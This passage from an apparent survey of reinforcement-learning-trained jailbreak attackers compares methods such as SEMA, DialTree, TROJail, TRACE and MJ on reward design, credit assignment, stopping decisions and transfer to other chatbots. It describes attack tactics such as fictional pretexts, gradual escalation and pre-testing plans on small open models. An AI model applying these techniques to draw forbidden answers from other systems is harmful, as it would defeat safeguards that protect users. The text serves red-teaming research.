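| Crescendo | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | 36.0% | 37.3% |
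| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.0% | 24.6% |
| Preference training | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| The plain request | 3.0% | 8.8% |

SEMA had the highest success rate against every victim model on both lists. On AdvBench, it succeeded on 77.2% of requests against Llama, its training victim, and on 83.3% against GPT-4.1-mini, which it had never attacked in training.

The two rows for supervised fine-tuning and preference training are the most informative about reinforcement learning, because Feng and colleagues built these attackers themselves from the same base model. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a group of plans for every request, and a program ran and scored them. The supervised version then learned to imitate the successful plans. The preference version learned to favour successful plans over failed ones, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Both reached less than half of SEMA's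 success rate.

One likely reason is that both methods reduce each plan to a success or a failure, while GRPO uses the size of every reward. GRPO also trains on newer samples because it keeps drawing plans from the current attacker, whereas the other versions collect a full round before they train. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations, but it does show that training the model on data it generates isn't enough to produce SEMA's results.

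The AdvBench average includes requests that SEMA trained on, because Feng and colleagues used a random 80% of the list for training and reported results on all 520 requests. Success rates on the remaining 20% were close to those on the training requests, so memorising particular requests seems to explain little of the result.

HarmBench is a better test of new requests, but the two columns in the table use different judges. With the stricter AdvBench judge, SEMA averages 48.7% on HarmBench and ADV-LLM, the one-turn attacker, averages 43.2%, so SEMA's lead is much smaller. ADV-LLM had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had trained it on HarmBench and against a close relative of the Llama victim.

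The comparison put the interactive attacks at a disadvantage. For Crescendo and several others, Feng and colleagues recorded a conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, then sent the attacker's messages unchanged to each of the three victims. For X-Teaming, they recorded the conversation with GPT-4o. Against Qwen and Llama, the attackers were therefore responding to replies the victim had never given. Reusing the messages makes the attacks easy to compare, but it removes the main advantage of reading replies.

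Feng and colleagues partly answered the objection in a later rerun, the SEMA-Auto comparison. They ran the interactive attacks that depend on an in-loop judge with the judges specified in the original papers, except for one whose judge they could not reproduce. X-Teaming's AdvBench average over the same three victims rose to 52.8%, so the original table had understated it considerably. SEMA still led with 80.0%, almost exactly its earlier score.

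### How much people still contributed

Feng and colleagues describe SEMA as learning without existing strategies or outside data. This is accurate in a narrow sense, because nobody gave the attacker a list of tactics or successful jailbreaks to copy. But with every request, the attacker receives a general instruction, written by people, to approach the forbidden answer through a roundabout conversation whose last message still leads to that answer. This instruction is a very broad strategy, and it is close to a definition of a multi-turn jailbreak.

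People also chose the forbidden requests, set the limit of seven turns, and decided what the reward should measure, giving the scoring model scales and worked examples. The reward may be the largest human contribution, given how badly the attacker did when the team replaced it. Feng and colleagues complained that earlier attacks relied on commercial models, but their own published code needs access to an OpenAI model to compute the reward during training. The finished attacker runs without it.

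The base model learned from text that probably includes discussions of jailbreaks and certainly includes a lot of human persuasion, so it is not surprising that the tactics in the published examples look familiar. One trained attacker pretends to be doing research for a novel. Another starts with general background questions and moves toward specifics, much as Crescendo does. Feng and colleagues show that an attacker can arrive at such tactics without being given them, but their examples don't include a kind of attack that people had not already thought of.

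Each attacker also tends to settle on one style, though separate training runs produced different styles, even from the same base model and requests. Feng and colleagues measured how much attacks on the same request differed in meaning. The average distance was 0.38 for SEMA, compared with 0.288 for ActorAttack and 0.466 for X-Teaming, but SEMA's figure pools the output of 14 attackers trained in different ways. Finding many different weaknesses in a chatbot would require training several attackers or adding a reward for variety.

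### Jailbreak-R1 and the value of existing jailbreaks

In the earlier *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write one-turn jailbreaks. They picked 2,000 varied human-written jailbreak messages from a public collection and had a model write new attacks based on them, along with the reasoning behind each. They first trained the attacker to imitate these, then used GRPO, also rewarding variety.

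It then went through a warm-up without a victim. One part of the warm-up reward checked whether the message still had the same purpose as the forbidden request, and another was higher for messages that differed from the rest of the group. Checking the message is a reasonable guard against drift when there is only one. It would work poorly for SEMA, because each of its messages may look harmless, so SEMA's reward checks the victim's reply instead.

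In the last phase, the attacker faced real victims, and a judge decided whether each attack had succeeded. Failed attacks received no reward, so Guo and colleagues made success more common by training the victim on harmful answers to weaken it. They made three versions and used them in order from weakest to strongest. When they used the original victim throughout, the reward did not rise steadily. SEMA addresses the same problem by giving partial credit for partial success, without weakening the victim.

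Guo and colleagues also trained a version called Jailbreak-R1-Zero without having it imitate existing jailbreaks. Its success rate averaged 55.9% across eight victim models, compared with 65.2% for the full version, and its attacks were less varied. When it succeeded, it needed fewer attempts, averaging 1.7 instead of 2.1. Without the examples, the attacker apparently explored less and settled on a few approaches that worked quickly.

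This is evidence that human jailbreaks can help train an attacker, at least one with a single turn and an all-or-nothing reward. SEMA scores highly without such examples, but its ablations don't include a version that first imitates known attacks, so whether they would improve it is unknown.

The success rates in the two papers are hard to compare. On HarmBench, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded against GPT-4o on 62.0% of requests in Guo and colleagues' test and 15.7% in the SEMA team's, although both used HarmBench's classifier as the judge. Guo and colleagues included HarmBench requests in their training list, but that can't explain the difference, because the SEMA team tested the same released attacker. The number of attempts might explain it, since Guo and colleagues allowed up to five when they measured how quickly an attack succeeds. If their success rate also counts any success within five attempts,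 a 15.7% chance on each attempt would give about 57%, assuming all requests are equally hard.

Guo and colleagues say their attacker is limited by having only one turn, because it can't improve on a message after seeing the victim's response. SEMA's attacker has more turns, but it can't do this either.

### What a fixed plan loses

A static attacker can't rephrase a message that the victim has just refused, and it can't stop once it has succeeded. SEMA usually writes as many messages as its limit allows, and its reward doesn't penalize extra turns, even those that made no difference. In one of the published conversations, the attacker makes nearly the same request seven times with slightly different pretexts.

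The extra turns can also undo a success. In the SEMA-Auto tests on HarmBench, Feng and colleagues found that SEMA's average success rate against five victims was 67.4% when they counted only the last reply and 83.8% when they counted a success at any turn. Some of that difference may come from the judge having more replies to misjudge, but much of it probably comes from conversations in which the victim complied and then, a few messages later, gave a safer or less relevant answer.

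The weakness is clearer against newer victim models. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model from 2026, SEMA's success rate on AdvBench was 54.8% with seven turns. The same team's interactive attacker reached 76.0% in an average of three turns.

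## Attackers trained to respond to the chatbot's replies

An interactive attacker is harder to train than a static one, partly because of credit assignment. In a five-turn conversation, the attacker makes five decisions, but the judge often gives its verdict only at the end. That verdict doesn't show which messages drew out the forbidden answer, which helped later messages succeed, and which made no difference.

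The simplest solution, basic GRPO, gives every message in a conversation the same credit. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Turns Matter* that this rewards turns that contributed nothing to a success and gives too little credit to useful turns in failed conversations.

Uniform credit is still correct on average. A useless message appears in failures about as often as in successes, so over many conversations the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel out. But the individual updates are noisy, so the attacker needs more conversations to learn the same thing. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce that noise.

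### Why a message can't be judged by its own reply

An alternative is to score every reply and reward each message accordingly. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier attackers trained this way. The attacker writes several candidate messages for the same turn, the victim answers each one, and a judge ranks the answers by harmfulness. The attacker then learns to prefer the messages that drew the most harmful answers.

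An attacker trained only on immediate replies can miss attacks that take several turns. Suppose a blunt opening draws a slightly harmful reply, scored 0.3, but makes the victim refuse everything afterwards, while a harmless opening draws a reply scored 0 but leads to one scored 0.9 two turns later. The attacker will learn to use the blunt opening.

Xiong and colleagues found that harmfulness scores in successful conversations stay low until the last turn and then jump, so they are little help in judging the earlier messages. In another experiment, they inserted extra messages at the start or midpoint of existing conversations and kept the attacker's other messages the same. Moderately harmful insertions raised the average score of the final reply. The most harmful insertions, including those the victim refused outright, lowered it well below its original level. A message's value therefore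 depends on how it affects the rest of the conversation, which the victim's immediate reply may not show.

### Branching conversations

One way to measure that effect is to continue the same conversation in several directions. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, trained an attacker called DialTree, or DialTree-RPO, in this way. (They are a different team from the one behind Jailbreak-R1.)

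During training, the attacker writes four candidate messages at each turn, along with reasoning that the victim doesn't see. The victim answers all four, and each resulting conversation can split into four again. Five turns could produce $4^5$, or 1,024, conversations, so a program prunes them after every turn. It removes conversations in which the attacker's output is malformed or the subject has changed, then keeps a random selection of the rest, up to a fixed limit. A conversation also ends if a safety classifier scores the victim's reply as harmful enough to count as a success.

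The reward is 1 if any reply in the conversation passes the classifier's threshold and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies this reward to the whole conversation. Several conversations in the tree share the same opening, so GRPO updates that opening once for each of them. If most of its continuations succeed while those of other openings fail, the combined updates make that opening more likely. Two conversations that first differ at turn 3 also allow a direct comparison of their third messages.

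In tests, the finished attacker held a single conversation of up to five turns for each of 200 HarmBench requests, without using the tree. Its ASR@1 averaged 81.5% over 12 victim models, compared with 37.3% for X-Teaming, the next best attack. During training, it had attacked only Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

Guo and colleagues measured how much each component contributed, using a smaller version of DialTree with two branches per turn and three victims. Replacing the tree with separate conversations lowered the success rate by an average of 9.8 points. Keeping the tree but removing the filters for malformed and off-topic branches lowered it by about 25 points. Removing only the off-topic filter, which guards against intent drift, lowered it by about 7. The filters therefore contributed more than the branching, probably in part because an unfiltered tree multiplies bad conversations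 along with good ones.

DialTree also had trouble assigning credit within a single message. The attacker has to write markers that separate its reasoning from the text meant for the victim. When a conversation failed, GRPO made everything in it less likely, including correctly written markers. Within 40 training steps, nearly all conversations contained malformed output and the reward had collapsed. Guo and colleagues then left the markers out of the update whenever a conversation had a negative advantage, which kept the share of malformed conversations below half for most of training.

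Long conversations remain difficult even with the tree. The success rate rose as the limit increased from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. Guo and colleagues suspect that a single reward at the end provides too little guidance over seven turns, and suggest adding rewards for intermediate steps.

The attacker first learned to imitate 397 conversations that the researchers had curated, so their description of the method as exploration "without manually curated data" is true only of the reinforcement learning stage that followed. The strategies they describe as new, such as gradual escalation, are new compared with those conversations, but people who write jailbreaks already knew them.

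### Extra scores for intermediate turns

TROJail rewards the attacker mainly for the harmfulness of the final reply, but it also gives each turn two smaller scores. The refusal score is zero if the victim refuses and otherwise equals the harmfulness of the reply. The relevance score measures how close the reply is in meaning to the forbidden request, and it counts for more as the conversation goes on. Xiong and colleagues chose the relevance score because replies moved steadily closer to the request in successful conversations but not in failed ones.

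Let $h_{i,s}$ be the sum of the two scores at turn $s$ of conversation $i$, which has $T_i$ turns. The message at turn $t$ then receives

$$\text{advantage}_{i,t} = \text{advantage of the final reply}_i + \lambda \sum_{s=t}^{T_i} \frac{h_{i,s} - \text{mean}(h)}{\text{standard deviation}(h)}.$$

The mean and standard deviation cover all turns of all conversations about the same request, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra scores. Because the sum runs from turn $t$ to the end, each message gets credit for the chatbot's direct reply and for later ones. This matters because the refusal score relies on immediate harmfulness, which by itself gave too little weight to later turns.

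Xiong and colleagues trained a separate attacker, with 3 billion parameters, against each of four victims. With three attempts per request, the success rate averaged 86.2% over three lists of requests, compared with 81.4% for attackers trained only on the final reply. Their ablation used Gemma-2-9B as the victim:

| Training reward | Average ASR@3 |
| --- | --- |
| Final reply only | 65.4% |
| Final reply and relevance score | 70.4% |
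| Final reply and refusal score | 75.5% |
| All three | 77.8% |

In the main comparison, the extra scores raised the success rate by 12.4 points against Gemma, 5.3 against Mistral, 1.4 against Llama and 0.2 against Qwen. Gemma accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total gain. There was little room for improvement against Qwen, since the simpler attacker already succeeded on 92% of requests. There was more room against Llama, where it succeeded on 79%, but the gain was still small.

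### Removing one turn at a time

TROJail's scores reflect its designers' beliefs about what a good conversation looks like. He et al. instead try to measure what each turn contributed. They take a finished conversation, remove one of the turns before the last (both the message and the reply), and have the victim model answer the final message again. If a previously successful attack now fails, they call the deleted turn critical, and if it still succeeds, they call the turn redundant.

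In successful conversations, 47.1% of the tested turns were critical and 52.9% were redundant. In failed conversations, deleting a turn made no difference 94.1% of the time. In the other 5.9%, the attack succeeded without the turn, which suggests that the turn had made the victim model more likely to refuse.

These percentages are rough. The victim generates a new final reply each time, so some turns may look critical only because the new reply happened to come out differently. A fair control would also regenerate the final reply without deleting any turns. The test can also miss turns that matter. If two turns do the same job, each looks redundant when deleted alone, even though deleting both would make the attack fail.

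He and colleagues built this test into the training of an attacker called TRACE. In an example with invented scores, a successful conversation has three turns. Turn 1 sets up a context, turn 2 is small talk, and turn 3 makes a forbidden request, R, within that context. The final reply scores 0.9, and the conversation's advantage within its group is +1.2.

Without turn 1, the final reply would score only 0.2, so the raw credit of turn 1 is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Without turn 2, the reply would score 0.8, so the raw credit of turn 2 is 0.1. TRACE standardises these raw credits by subtracting their mean (0.4) and dividing by their standard deviation (0.3), which gives $z_1 = +1$ and $z_2 = -1$. Apart from a cap on extreme values of $z$, it then computes a multiplier for each turn before the last:

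$$m_t = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\,(T-1)\,\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s<T} e^{z_s}}.$$

The last turn always has a multiplier of 1. If $\lambda$ is 0, every multiplier is 1, so every turn gets equal credit. A larger $\lambda$ moves more credit toward the turns that mattered. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the multipliers are about 1.38 for turn 1 and 0.62 for turn 2.

| Turn | Harmfulness of its own reply | Final score without the turn | Uniform credit | Masked credit |
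| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (sets up the context) | 0.0 | 0.2 | +1.20 | +1.66 |
| 2 (small talk) | 0.1 | 0.8 | +1.20 | +0.74 |
| 3 (makes request R) | 0.9 | not tested | +1.20 | +1.20 |

Rewarding each turn only for its own reply would have given turn 1 no credit. Masked credit gives turn 1 the largest share and keeps the total at 3.60. The small talk still gets some positive credit, so training also makes it more likely, but less strongly.

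The formula can exaggerate small differences between turns. When only two turns come before the last, standardising always turns their credits into +1 and −1, unless they are equal. Raw credits of 0.11 and 0.10 would have produced the same multipliers as the example's 0.7 and 0.1, even though a difference of 0.01 is probably noise.

Deleting a message from a failed conversation usually changes nothing, so TRACE assigns blame by comparing each message with successful conversations against the same victim. He and colleagues found that successful conversations usually begin with harmless messages and become more harmful later, while failed ones often start too aggressively or stay harmless for too long. A classifier labels every message as safe, controversial or unsafe, and a message gets more blame if its label is rare at that stage of successful conversations. For example, if 80% of successful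 openings are safe and 5% are unsafe, an unsafe opening gets a large share of the blame for a failure. Messages unusually far in meaning from the request also get more blame. Any message that the victim refuses receives a separate penalty, whether or not the conversation later succeeds.

The ablation added these parts one by one. The figures average ASR@1 over three victims and three lists of requests, with each attacker tested on the victim it trained against.

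| Training method | Average ASR@1 |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform credit (plain GRPO) | 72.4% |
| Masked credit for successes | 77.5% |
| The same, with blame assigned in failures | 81.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for refusals | 85.0% |

Masking accounts for about 5 of the 12.6 points gained. The rest comes from rules about refusals, relevance and timing, which resemble TROJail's extra scores. Masking also takes a lot of compute, because every successful five-turn conversation requires four more replies from the victim.

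In He and colleagues' tests, TROJail averaged 70.0%, lower than their plain GRPO attacker, whereas Xiong and colleagues had found that TROJail scored higher than plain GRPO. Both teams started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and trained on AdvBench, but they used partly different victims and presumably different implementations. A gap of a few points between two credit rules is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the same team trained both attackers under the same conditions.

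### Separate comparisons for each turn

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, made such a comparison, using a method that doesn't require deleting turns. During training, a judge scores every reply, and each message gets credit for its own reply and all later ones. If $r_{i,t}$ is the score of the reply at turn $t$ of conversation $i$, the message at that turn is worth

$$G_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + r_{i,t+1} + \dots + r_{i,T}.$$

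The main version of MJ then applies GRPO's formula separately at each turn, comparing $G_{i,t}$ only with the values at the same turn in other conversations about the same request. Another version standardises the immediate score and the sum of later scores separately, then adds them with adjustable weights.

This is meant to stop a message from getting credit for replies that came before it. Suppose the replies in conversation A score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, while those in conversation B score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. B has the higher total, 1.6 against 1.1, so uniform credit based on totals would favour B's last message even though it drew the lower-scoring reply. At turn 3, MJ compares only 0.9 with 0.2 and favours A's message. At turn 1, it compares the full totals and favours B's. Uniform credit based only on the last reply, as in SEMA, avoids this particular mistake because it doesn't add scores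 from different turns.

When MJ was allowed three attempts and a success at any of five turns counted, its main version averaged 98.3% over four victims and three lists. SEMA averaged 86.6% in the same comparison. Park and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their turn-by-turn credit, but their own ablation suggests otherwise. They trained the same attacker with uniform credit from the last reply:

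| Credit rule | ASR@3, training victim | ASR@1, training victim | ASR@1, other victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, from the last reply | 97.2% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| MJ, main version | 96.8% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| MJ, adjustable version | 98.6% | 87.4% | 87.5% |

Uniform credit did about as well as MJ with three attempts and was about 3 to 4 points behind with one, so most of MJ's lead over SEMA must have other causes. MJ's attacker reads the victim's replies, and it starts from a newer and larger model than the SEMA attacker that Park and colleagues trained for the comparison. Its instructions also contain detailed strategy advice written by people.

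Park and colleagues also tested the short-sighted reward directly, by crediting each message only for the reply it received. The attacker's ASR@3 against its training victim was 90.6%, compared with 97.3% when later replies counted equally. Across four other victims it was 73.1%, compared with 78.9%. But against GPT-OSS-20B, the most resistant of those four, the short-sighted attacker did better on two of the three lists, succeeding on 27.0% of HarmBench requests compared with 16.5%. Counting later replies usually helps, but the resulting strategy may depend on how one particular victim tends to continue the conversation.

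### Denser rewards and longer episodes

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, varied one part of the training set-up at a time. They conclude that an attacker's success depends mainly on dense rewards, which give graded feedback instead of a pass or fail, and on longer episodes. An episode is the sequence of steps an attacker takes before it starts again.

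Their attacker is much simpler than the others. A small neural network chooses one of five ways to rewrite a jailbreak template, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a separate language model does the rewriting. The dense reward measures how close the victim's answers are in meaning to a set of reference answers. The sparse reward is 1 if this similarity is above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The attacker receives a reward after every step in both cases, so the experiment compares graded feedback with pass-or-fail feedback. It does not compare feedback during a conversation with feedback at its end.

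| Victim | Success with dense reward | Success with sparse reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.8% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.4% | 63.1% |
| Tiny-aya | 49.4% | 59.2% |

The dense reward did better only on the two Llama models, and the confidence intervals overlapped for both. When the researchers placed filters around the victim to block harmful messages and replies, the dense reward did better in every combination tested. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail rewards work poorly when successes are rare, because the attacker seldom receives any signal. Graded rewards can lead the attacker to improve similarity without improving the attack when successes are common.

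Longer episodes also gave mixed results. Episodes of up to 50 steps worked better than episodes of 5 against the Llama models, but 5 steps worked best against Qwen, and length made little difference against Tiny-aya. The attacker did worse with ten kinds of rewriting than with five, even though the ten included the original five. As with SEMA's limit of ten turns, a larger set of possible attacks made a good one harder to find.

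The success measure is also weak. An answer counts as a success if it resembles the reference answer and contains no refusal words, but the researchers acknowledge that some reference answers may be refusals. The experiment supports using graded rewards when the victim nearly always refuses, but not a general rule that denser rewards or longer episodes work better.

### Learning when to stop

An interactive attack also needs a rule for when to stop. TROJail and TRACE use a judge that checks each reply during the conversation and ends it as soon as one passes a threshold. Feng and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and can inflate success rates, because the judge sometimes accepts a reply by mistake and the attack then stops there. The inflation is worst if the same judge also does the final scoring.

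In SEMA-Auto, the same researchers' successor to SEMA, the attacker model decides when to end the conversation. Before every message after the first, it writes a marker meaning "continue" or "stop". If it stops, an outside judge scores the chatbot's last reply. An attacker that stops too early ends up with a refusal or a partial answer, while one that continues too long may lose an answer it already had.

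Ordinary GRPO failed to teach the attacker when to stop. Within one or two updates, the attacker either always stopped after one turn or never stopped and used all its turns, and it never recovered. Feng and colleagues call this decision collapse. They saw both outcomes with the same model and settings, depending only on the random seed. They tried a penalty for extra turns, a bonus for stopping after a success and several changes to the advantage, but nearly every attacker still collapsed or came close.

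They identify three causes. One is that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, was already bad at recognising success. It stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and continued after 56.9% of replies that fulfilled the request but included a disclaimer. Swapping the order of the two options in its instructions raised its stopping rate from 3.9% to 44%. If a model barely distinguishes a refusal from a success, an update that makes it more likely to stop after one also makes it more likely to stop after the other. Collapse occurred even when the researchers blocked the direct update to the decision, so changes elsewhere in the model were enough to cause it.

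Another cause is that GRPO can only compare choices the attacker makes. Suppose the probability of stopping has fallen to 1% and the attacker faces the decision once in each conversation in a group of ten. About 90% of the time, it won't stop in any of them. No conversation then earns the bonus for stopping correctly, so the bonus, whatever its size, doesn't change how any conversation scores relative to the group average.

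The remaining cause is that GRPO judges each conversation relative to the others in its group, while the decision to stop should depend only on whether the latest reply fulfils the request. Suppose the attacker correctly stops after a reply that scores 0.92, but the other conversations in its group end with scores of 0.98. Its advantage is negative, so the update discourages a correct decision. In a group of failures, the update could encourage stopping after a reply that scores 0.5 because the others scored 0.1.

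### Supervising the decision separately

Feng and colleagues' solution has two stages. They first turn attack plans that the model wrote in advance into practice conversations, marked with the correct decisions to stop or continue. A scoring model rates each reply with SEMA's reward. If a reply scores at least 0.9, the program cuts the conversation there and adds a stop marker. If no reply scores that high, every marker in the conversation is a continue marker. The attacker then learns to imitate these conversations. Only 13% of the plans succeeded, so the training gives failed conversations less weight to keep the attacker from learning mostly to continue.

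This stage alone did not prevent collapse when ordinary GRPO followed it. In the second stage, the researchers therefore train the messages and the decisions with separate signals:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{GRPO loss} + \alpha \times \text{decision loss}, \qquad \text{decision loss} = -\log p(\text{correct decision}).$$

Training minimizes a total loss that combines the GRPO loss with a decision loss, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the decision loss. The GRPO loss depends on the reward for the final reply. The decision loss is an average over all decisions after the first message, and the score of the latest reply determines which decision was correct.

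This signal can teach the attacker to make choices that it no longer makes. If the attacker should have stopped but gave stopping a probability of 1%, the loss is $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6, and the update pushes strongly toward stopping. The attacker doesn't have to stop by chance first, and the other conversations in the group don't affect which decision counts as correct. Training still collapsed when decision supervision was used without the first stage, so the method needs both the first stage and decision supervision.

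Feng and colleagues measured the attacker's decisions to stop or continue by balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on cases where it should stop and on cases where it should continue. An attacker that always makes the same choice scores 0.5. With $\alpha = 0$, which is ordinary GRPO after the first stage, balanced accuracy was 0.597. It rose to 0.921 as they increased $\alpha$. Every positive value they tried also produced a higher attack success rate than ordinary GRPO. The best of the alternative remedies, a penalty for extra turns, reached 0.724 with one starting model but fell to 0.500 with another.

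SEMA-Auto used an average of 2.7 turns on AdvBench and 3.7 on HarmBench, compared with seven for SEMA. Half of its successful conversations ended within two turns, while failed ones averaged 5.5 turns on AdvBench and 7.6 on HarmBench. Its ASR@1 on AdvBench averaged 82.6% across five victim models, compared with 74.5% for SEMA and 53.5% for TRACE.

The attacker no longer needs a judge during the conversation, but it has learned GPT-4.1's standard, because GPT-4.1's scores defined the correct decisions in training. If those scores are too high for a certain kind of reply, the attacker will tend to stop when it gets one. An independent final judge can catch this error, but only after the attacker has stopped.

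SEMA-Auto gives every message in a conversation the same credit for the last reply, which is what TRACE and MJ set out to improve. Its success rate is higher, but the attackers differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude that uniform credit is better. Stopping early makes uniform credit less of a problem, because a conversation of two or three turns has few messages that could get the wrong credit. Together with MJ's ablation, this suggests that precise credit assignment helps but isn't essential in conversations this short.

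The number of turns also depends on what counts as success during training. Feng and colleagues varied the score at which the attacker should stop. The attacker used an average of 1.02 turns with a threshold of 0.7 and 2.47 with a threshold of 0.95. Yet the final validation rewards were nearly identical across all the thresholds they tried, between 0.919 and 0.937.

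## How results change from one victim model to another

The same attacker can succeed on most requests against one chatbot and on almost none against another. It also matters whether the attacker was trained against that chatbot. SEMA was trained against Llama-3.1-8B, so its success rate against GPT-4.1-mini measures how well its attacks transfer to a new victim, but its rate against Llama-3.1-8B does not.

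Researchers usually train the attacker against one inexpensive open model and then test it on other models. These transfer results estimate what someone could do to a chatbot they have never practised on. In counter-training, researchers instead train a new attacker against each victim they want to test, to estimate what someone could do after tens of thousands of practice conversations with that victim.

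### What a transfer success rate measures

Some papers also report a transfer success rate, which is narrower than an ASR. The researchers run attacks against a source victim, keep the ones that succeed, and send only those to a target victim:

$$\text{transfer success rate} = \frac{\text{attacks that succeed on both victims}}{\text{attacks that succeed on the source victim}}.$$

The transfer rate's denominator leaves out every attack that failed on the source model, so an attacker that rarely succeeds can still have a high transfer rate. Suppose two attackers each try 200 requests once.

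| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds on the source | 10 | 160 |
| Succeeds on both | 9 | 112 |
| Succeeds only on the target | 3 | 8 |
| Transfer success rate | 90% | 70% |
| ASR on the target | 6% | 60% |

A's transfer rate is higher, but B breaks ten times as many requests on the target.

Feng and colleagues report both kinds of figure for SEMA and its rivals. These are the AdvBench results with Qwen2.5-3B as the source and GPT-4.1-mini as the target:

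| Attacker | ASR on the source | ASR on the target | Transfer success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEMA | 79.9% | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| Crescendo | 36.0% | 48.5% | 78.6% |
| ActorAttack | 8.8% | 13.3% | 71.1% |
| FlipAttack (one turn) | 1.7% | 31.4% | 11.1% |
| ADV-LLM (one turn) | 68.1% | 6.7% | 7.9% |

ActorAttack resembles attacker A in that its respectable-looking transfer rate is based on fewer than a tenth of the requests. FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its text, succeeded on about nine requests against Qwen, and one of them also worked on GPT-4.1-mini. Crescendo's 78.6% hardly measures transfer, because the team had originally recorded its messages in conversations with GPT-4.1-mini.

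SEMA did well on every measure. Its transfer rate was 85.1% from Qwen to Llama-3.1-8B and 91.1% from Llama to GPT-4.1-mini, and on HarmBench the three rates ranged from 78.0% to 88.6%. The figures in the table also imply that about 46% of the SEMA plans that failed on Qwen worked on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with about 8% for ActorAttack.

Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit transfer by testing attack plans on a small open model and sending only the successful ones to a commercial chatbot. For SEMA, this would raise the success rate per plan sent from 83.3% to 92.6%. It would help ActorAttack far more, but the attacker would have to keep generating plans for the 91% of requests on which the first plan failed against the small model.

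### Five ordinary victims

In the SEMA-Auto paper, Feng and colleagues tested attackers on five victims without counter-training. SEMA-Auto, SEMA, TRACE and TROJail had all been trained only against Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives ASR@1 on AdvBench.

| Attacker | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEMA-Auto | 87.1% | 77.5% | 89.2% | 83.1% | 76.0% |
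| SEMA | 79.6% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 54.8% |
| TRACE | 76.3% | 62.9% | 61.2% | 46.0% | 21.0% |
| X-Teaming | 51.3% | 46.5% | 60.6% | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| TROJail | 50.4% | 33.7% | 13.8% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Jailbreak-R1 (one turn) | 20.4% | 15.8% | 14.6% | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| FlipAttack (one turn) | 1.7% | 1.0% | 28.7% | 20.0% | 30.4% |

SEMA-Auto did better against three models it was not trained against than against its training victim, and only slightly worse against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its HarmBench rates were 95.6%, 77.4%, 90.6%, 80.5% and 66.7%, in the same order.

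TROJail and TRACE transferred much less well. TROJail's rate fell from 33.7% on its training victim to 3.7% on GPT-4o. Its attacker has only 3 billion parameters, but size can't fully explain the drop, because a SEMA-Auto attacker of about the same size reached 78.1% against GPT-4o. Larger attackers didn't always transfer better, either. A 14-billion-parameter SEMA-Auto beat the 7-billion-parameter version in the table on four victims but reached only 69.8% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

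FlipAttack shows the opposite pattern. It almost never succeeded on the two small models but succeeded 30.4% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the earlier SEMA tests, Qwen almost never refused FlipAttack's messages, yet it gave a harmful answer to only 1.7% of them. Small models apparently can't decode the disguised request well enough to answer it. A more capable victim can therefore be easier to attack, and how victims rank on safety depends on the attack used.

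SEMA-Auto adjusts conversation length to the victim. Across the two lists of requests, it averaged 2.7 turns against Qwen, 3.7 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 6.3 against Gemini 3.5 Flash, a harder victim that Feng and colleagues added for this comparison.

### What makes an attack transfer

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports that whether a jailbreak carries over to another model can be predicted from how strongly it works on the source model and how similarly the two models represent the same text internally. ADV-LLM's results fit the second predictor. Its developers trained it against Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B. Of its successful attacks on Qwen, 70.1% also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 7.9% on GPT-4.1-mini.

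How well an attacker does against new victims also seems to depend on which victim it trained against. In *PsychJail* (2026), a paper on attackers that learn multi-turn persuasion, those trained against the more robust Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 84% success on victims they had not seen. The attacker trained against Mistral-7B succeeded on 94.6% of requests to that model but only 57.2% of requests to others. An attacker that succeeds easily in training is under little pressure to learn subtler tactics. However, the comparison favours the attackers trained against robust models, because their unseen victims included the easier Mistral-7B, while the Mistral-trained attacker was tested on only harder ones.

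Park and colleagues also saw strong transfer from a resistant training victim. An MJ attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B averaged about 98% success when they used it unchanged on GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under their scoring, the attacker had up to 15 chances per request (three attempts of five turns each), so the result is not comparable with SEMA-Auto's single-attempt 76.0% on the Flash version of DeepSeek.

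### Counter-training against four hardened models

Attacks rarely transferred to newer models with stronger safety training. Feng and colleagues tried five trained attackers, including SEMA-Auto, on OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, on GPT-5.4 and on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. No attacker's success rate exceeded 19.5% on either list of requests, or 3.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The team then counter-trained SEMA-Auto, SEMA and TRACE against each of these models and against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Each cell below gives ASR@1 on AdvBench, then on HarmBench.

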